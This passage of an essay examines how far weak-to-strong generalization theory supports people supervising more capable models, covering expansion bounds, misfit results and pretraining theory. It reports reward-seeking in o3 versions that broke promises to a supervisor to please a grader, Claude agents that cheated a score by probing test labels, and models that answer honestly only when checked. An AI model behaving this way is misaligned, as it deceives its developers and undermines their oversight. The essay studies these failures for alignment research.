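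Experiments on four image datasets supported this. Students outperformed their biased teachers when both were trained on data with the same imbalance, but the improvement shrank as Liu and colleagues made the student's data more balanced. A more balanced set may simply contain more of the images that a biased teacher labels badly. Liu and colleagues also retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a training loss that penalises it less for disagreeing with wrong labels. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

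### When disagreement is a good sign

In Theorem B.1, a higher e weakens the guarantee. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion for models that predict numbers instead of classes. They measure error as the average squared difference and call the student's error on the weak labels its misfit:

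student's true error ≤ teacher's true error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3. The proof assumes that the functions available to the student include the correct one and form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. Training picks the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's, and a version of Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality. If the teacher's function is in the set, the student copies it exactly and the misfit is zero. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, with an extra error term when the set isn't convex.

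In both theories, disagreement that the student cannot avoid counts as correcting the teacher. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student can represent the correct function, so whatever it fails to fit is the teacher's error. Theorem B.1 doesn't rely on this assumption and guarantees only the corrections that expansion forces, so any further disagreement may be a new mistake. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models' roles in one experiment, so that the student had the poorer representation, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain.

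In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study linear students that minimise squared error. In the simplest case, the student copies the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In their example, the teachers all have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 if it can't represent the largest component of the teacher's error and 6 if it can. It can do worse than its teacher because it also can't fully represent the correct function. This matches what Burns and colleagues saw when they mixed random and systematic errors, since a linear student could represent the teacher's mistakes but not the random flips.

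Li and Cai also proved that unlabelled data can't always show which outcome has occurred. They constructed two situations with identical inputs, weak labels and trained students, but different correct answers. The student's squared error is 1 higher than the teacher's in one situation and 3 lower in the other. Lang and colleagues' guarantee also depends on true labels. Comparing the student's answers with the teacher's is enough to measure e, but the film-review test needed true labels to calculate α and to find the mislabelled reviews it used to measure c.

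## How far does the theory reach when people supervise models more capable than themselves?

The theory shows that a student can correct a weaker teacher, but its guarantee depends on conditions that people can check only on tasks they can judge. It also does not cover several parts of the problem that OpenAI's superalignment team set out to solve.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems bound how often the student gives the wrong label, but PGR also depends on the ceiling model's error rate, which the theorems don't include. In the running example, the teacher is wrong on 20% of examples and the student on at most 10%. If the ceiling model is wrong on 8%, the student has recovered at least 10 of the 12 available percentage points, a PGR of at least 0.83. If the ceiling model makes no mistakes, the same bound guarantees a PGR of only 0.5. An overseer who doesn't know how well the model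 could perform with perfect supervision therefore can't tell from the bound how much of its ability remains unused.

The labels in the theory come from a fixed list, such as positive and negative. This suits a reward model but not an assistant that writes essays or programs, where many different outputs can be correct. The theorems also don't cover the next stage of RLHF, which trains the assistant against the reward model. An error limit of 10% is an average over a fixed population of examples, but training the assistant to score highly changes that population, and the assistant may come to favour the responses that the reward model overrates. Burns and colleagues listed the effect of such optimization on weakly supervised reward models as an open problem.

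Lang and colleagues don't propose a new training method, but they sketch what one might look like. A developer would look for a type of student and a definition of neighbours that together give high expansion, then train the student to fit the weak labels while staying as robust as possible.

The student in the theory is a function from examples to labels, with no beliefs about who is grading it. If a model answers honestly only when it expects someone to check, the bound still holds for the population on which the overseer measured the model's disagreement with the weak labels. But unchecked questions are different examples, and the bound doesn't extend to them unless they have enough checked questions as neighbours and the model treats both alike.

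### Checking the conditions

Expansion is a property of the whole population of examples, and earlier papers that relied on it had not proved that anyone could estimate it from finite data. Lang and colleagues did. For pseudolabel correction, their procedure works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of examples that the teacher labelled correctly and a sample that it labelled wrongly.
2. For each wrongly labelled example, generate a correctly labelled neighbour. Two random samples of film reviews will almost never contain a pair of paraphrases, so the neighbours have to be made.
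3. Train a student. Divide the share of generated neighbours that it gets right by the share of correctly labelled examples that it gets right. (Strictly, the student must also be robust on them.)
4. Repeat this for other students of the same type. The lowest ratio is the estimate of c.

Theorem 5.1 limits how far the estimate can exceed the true value. This margin shrinks as the samples grow and widens for more flexible types of student. The film-review test set has only about 100 to 170 wrongly labelled reviews in each class. For samples this small, the formal version of the theorem gives a margin above 4 at 95% confidence, even for the simplest type of student, while c normally lies between 0 and 1. Worst-case formulas like this one are usually pessimistic, so the real error may be much smaller, but the theorem gives no support to the particular values of c in the experiment.

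The fourth step is also hard to compute. Checking expansion for every possible set of examples is coNP-complete. A single badly expanding set proves that the condition fails, but nobody knows an efficient way to confirm that no such set exists. The theorems require expansion only for the sets that a student could produce, but Lang and colleagues leave open whether this smaller check is any easier, so they use a heuristic search through only five students.

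For a human overseer, the first two steps are the greater obstacle. Sorting examples by whether their labels are correct requires true labels. Making neighbours does too, because each neighbour must have the same correct answer as the original example. Even the classifier that checked the film-review paraphrases was wrong on about 11% of test reviews, although it was trained on true labels.

It follows, though Lang and colleagues do not say so, that an overseer who cannot judge a task cannot confirm that the theorem's conditions hold there. Such an overseer could still measure e and how often rewording a question changes the student's answer, but not α or c. Lang and colleagues meant their procedure to provide evidence that their assumptions hold on real data, and never proposed it as a safety check.

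One reply is that people could check the conditions on easier tasks and extrapolate. Burns and colleagues raised a version of this idea when they asked whether scaling laws could predict generalization error across many orders of magnitude. They also suggested having third-grade pupils supervise a strong model, since adults would know the answers that the pupils did not.

To extend the theory to people supervising more capable models, we would have to assume that an overseer's mistakes on hard tasks lie as close to correctly labeled examples as mistakes on easy tasks do, and that the student stays equally robust. The first assumption is doubtful. An overseer who gets an easy question wrong through haste or a misleading word can often label a paraphrase of it correctly, but a mistake on a hard question may come from a misunderstanding that affects every version of the question.

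Results can also change between tasks of similar difficulty. Wen and colleagues tested their second-best method, which Claude agents had developed on chat preferences, on mathematics and coding. It reached a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. They attributed this to the method's reliance on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on coding. They could see the failure because they had true labels for both tasks.

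### Students that can predict their overseers

Burns and colleagues concede that their experiments may make weak supervision look easier than it will be. Their large models had no special practice in predicting small models' answers. Future models trained on human text may predict human judgments very well, and could learn to give the answer their overseer would give, even when it is wrong.

In the theory, this would show up as lower expansion. The value of c is the lowest over all students of the chosen type, so a more flexible type can only reduce it or leave it unchanged. Suppose the type includes a perfect copy of the overseer's judgment, and the overseer usually gives reworded questions the same answer. The copy is then robust on most of the correctly labelled examples. None of these robust examples can have a wrongly labelled neighbour, because the copy would answer the two differently.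 If the robust examples make up more than the share q that the expansion condition exempts, c is zero. The guarantee then fails because the student can imitate the overseer, even though the overseer is no worse than before.

The 2023 finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes offers limited reassurance, since their teachers were small models rather than people. Reinforcement learning may also push models towards a related habit, pursuing the grader's approval instead of what their developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The two aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers separated them by changing what the models believed.

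Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose, in a coding task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work. The models were intermediate versions from o3's reinforcement learning at OpenAI and had no safety training.

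| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Its tendency to side with the grader against users or developers also rose during training across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied. Højmark and colleagues used no weak labels and did not measure PGR, so their evidence about weak-to-strong generalization is only indirect. But it suggests that the imitation Burns and colleagues worried about can grow as a side effect of training for capability.

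A student that corrects its overseers must sometimes disagree with them, so very low disagreement would be a warning sign. But the overseers would need to know their own error rate to judge how low is too low.

### Knowledge that people never wrote down

Burns and colleagues concede a second difference, in what the student learned during pretraining. Their large models had probably already seen text resembling many of the test questions, with human-level answers. A superhuman model may instead have knowledge that no person ever expressed, acquired for example through reinforcement learning, and this latent knowledge may be harder to elicit.

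The theorems take the student's weak error and robustness as given and don't explain how training produces them. On the film reviews, the SentenceBERT student could correct its teacher because pretraining had given it a useful representation of meaning. If a model's superhuman knowledge is less accessible than its knowledge of what looks right to people, training on human labels may lead it to rely on the latter, and the theory doesn't rule this out.

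Burns and colleagues found some signs that weak labels can elicit latent ability. In their image experiment, the students that outperformed AlexNet had been pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without class labels. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers also trained a linear classifier to read the answer from a large model's internal activations. With true labels, the classifier reached 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the classifier on true labels, its accuracy rose to 78%. Weak supervision had made the correct answer easier to read from the model's activations, although the classifier still needed true labels to find it.

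Two theory papers from 2026 examine what pretraining contributes. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a reward that is the sum of several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in a high-dimensional space. In their setup, pretraining has narrowed each direction to a subspace of dimension s, and the weak teacher has almost found its own task's direction. They prove that a student trained on the teacher's outputs finds that direction in roughly s^(3/2) steps, regardless of the size of the full space. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 steps for a subspace of 100 dimensions.

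The theorem proves that weak supervision can elicit a feature the student had learned only approximately. However, the guaranteed accuracy of the student's direction is no better than the teacher's, so the theorem doesn't show that the student can correct its teacher's errors on the target task. It does show that the student learns faster and keeps its abilities on other tasks. But it assumes that pretraining has found the right subspace, which is uncertain for superhuman knowledge.

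Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also represent the correct concept as a direction. Let D be the distance between the student's direction and the correct one. Near the correct direction, training on weak labels pulls the student towards it with a strength of at least:

μD² − φD

Here μ is a positive constant that depends on the task, and φ bounds the bias from the teacher's mistakes. The expression is positive only while D is greater than φ/μ. The student therefore improves at first, but the guarantee ends at a distance that depends on the teacher's bias.

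Pretraining has to bring the student close enough to the correct direction for this pull to take effect. In this model, a student that starts from a random point learns nothing, even from true labels. The proof guarantees success only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the type of network, although simulations worked from as far as about 50 degrees. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of intermediate versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models, and found that students began to outperform their teachers only after a fairly sharp transition during pretraining. This is good evidence that pretraining matters, but neither family is superhuman, so the experiments can't show whether pretraining also prepares a model to reveal knowledge that its overseers lack.

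### From easy cases to hard ones

People may be able to label easy examples reliably and leave the hard ones unlabelled, hoping the student will still get them right. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalization. It has the same form as coverage expansion, with the hard examples as the uncovered ones. Theorem 4.2 bounds the student's error on the hard examples if they have enough neighbours among the easy ones.

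Lang and colleagues tested this bound on the film reviews that contained neither of the teacher's two words. The bound capped the student's error at 37% on negative reviews and 33% on positive ones. The student's highest errors in five runs were 16% and 29%, both within the bound and much better than guessing.

But these reviews are no harder to judge than the labelled ones. A review that calls a film dreadful is uncovered only because the teacher doesn't look for that word, and removing "incredible" from a covered review makes it uncovered without making its sentiment harder to judge. The experiment shows that the student can generalize to different wording. A difficult mathematical proof may have no paraphrase that a non-expert could check. An overseer could count a simplified version of a problem as a neighbour, but the two may have different correct answers. A program might work on the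 simplified problem and fail on the full one, so a student that judged it correctly in both cases would not be robust.

The coding test by Wen and colleagues comes closer to the real problem. They trained students on easy to medium programming problems and tested them on data that also included harder ones, up to very hard. The best method recovered only half as much of the gap in this test as it did on mathematics. In both cases the researchers could establish the correct answers independently.

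### What newer experiments add

Some of the methods that the Claude agents found by trial and error resemble the conditions in the theory. One method favoured examples whose weak label matched those of nearby examples in the student's representation, combined this with other signals, and reached a PGR of 0.75. Another showed the student each pair of responses in both orders and rewarded it for giving the same verdict, which is a form of robustness. It reached 0.93, although consistency training had not helped in OpenAI's experiments. Because the agents' methods combine several techniques, their scores don't show how much consistency contributed.

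The agents also found ways to raise PGR without learning from the teacher. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and had the student choose it. Others worked out the true label of a test example by changing their prediction for it and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. In a later project, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy. The agents again had a score to improve, but people would have no such score for a task they could not evaluate.

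Weak teachers can also help with open-ended generation and reinforcement learning. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) used 4-billion-parameter teachers to guide 8-billion-parameter students on tasks such as mathematics and logical reasoning. At each step, their method strengthens the part of the student's update that lies along the direction in which the teacher changed during its own training. Students reached their teacher's level with 33–67% fewer updates than with ordinary reinforcement learning, then surpassed that level. But the reward came from programs that checked the answers, not from the teacher, so the result doesn't carry over to tasks that neither people nor programs can check.

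### OpenAI's position in late 2026

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It was published on November 30, 2026, with about seven months left of the four years OpenAI had given itself in 2023. The essay argues that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Laboratories would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as human abilities and confidence in alignment techniques grow.

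Lang and colleagues' theory has no term for the size of the capability gap, so it can't be used to work out where such a limit should lie. A smaller gap would still make the theory easier to use. People could judge more of the model's tasks directly, and the tasks they couldn't judge would be closer to those on which they had measured α and c, although confidence in weak supervision on those harder tasks would still depend on extrapolation.
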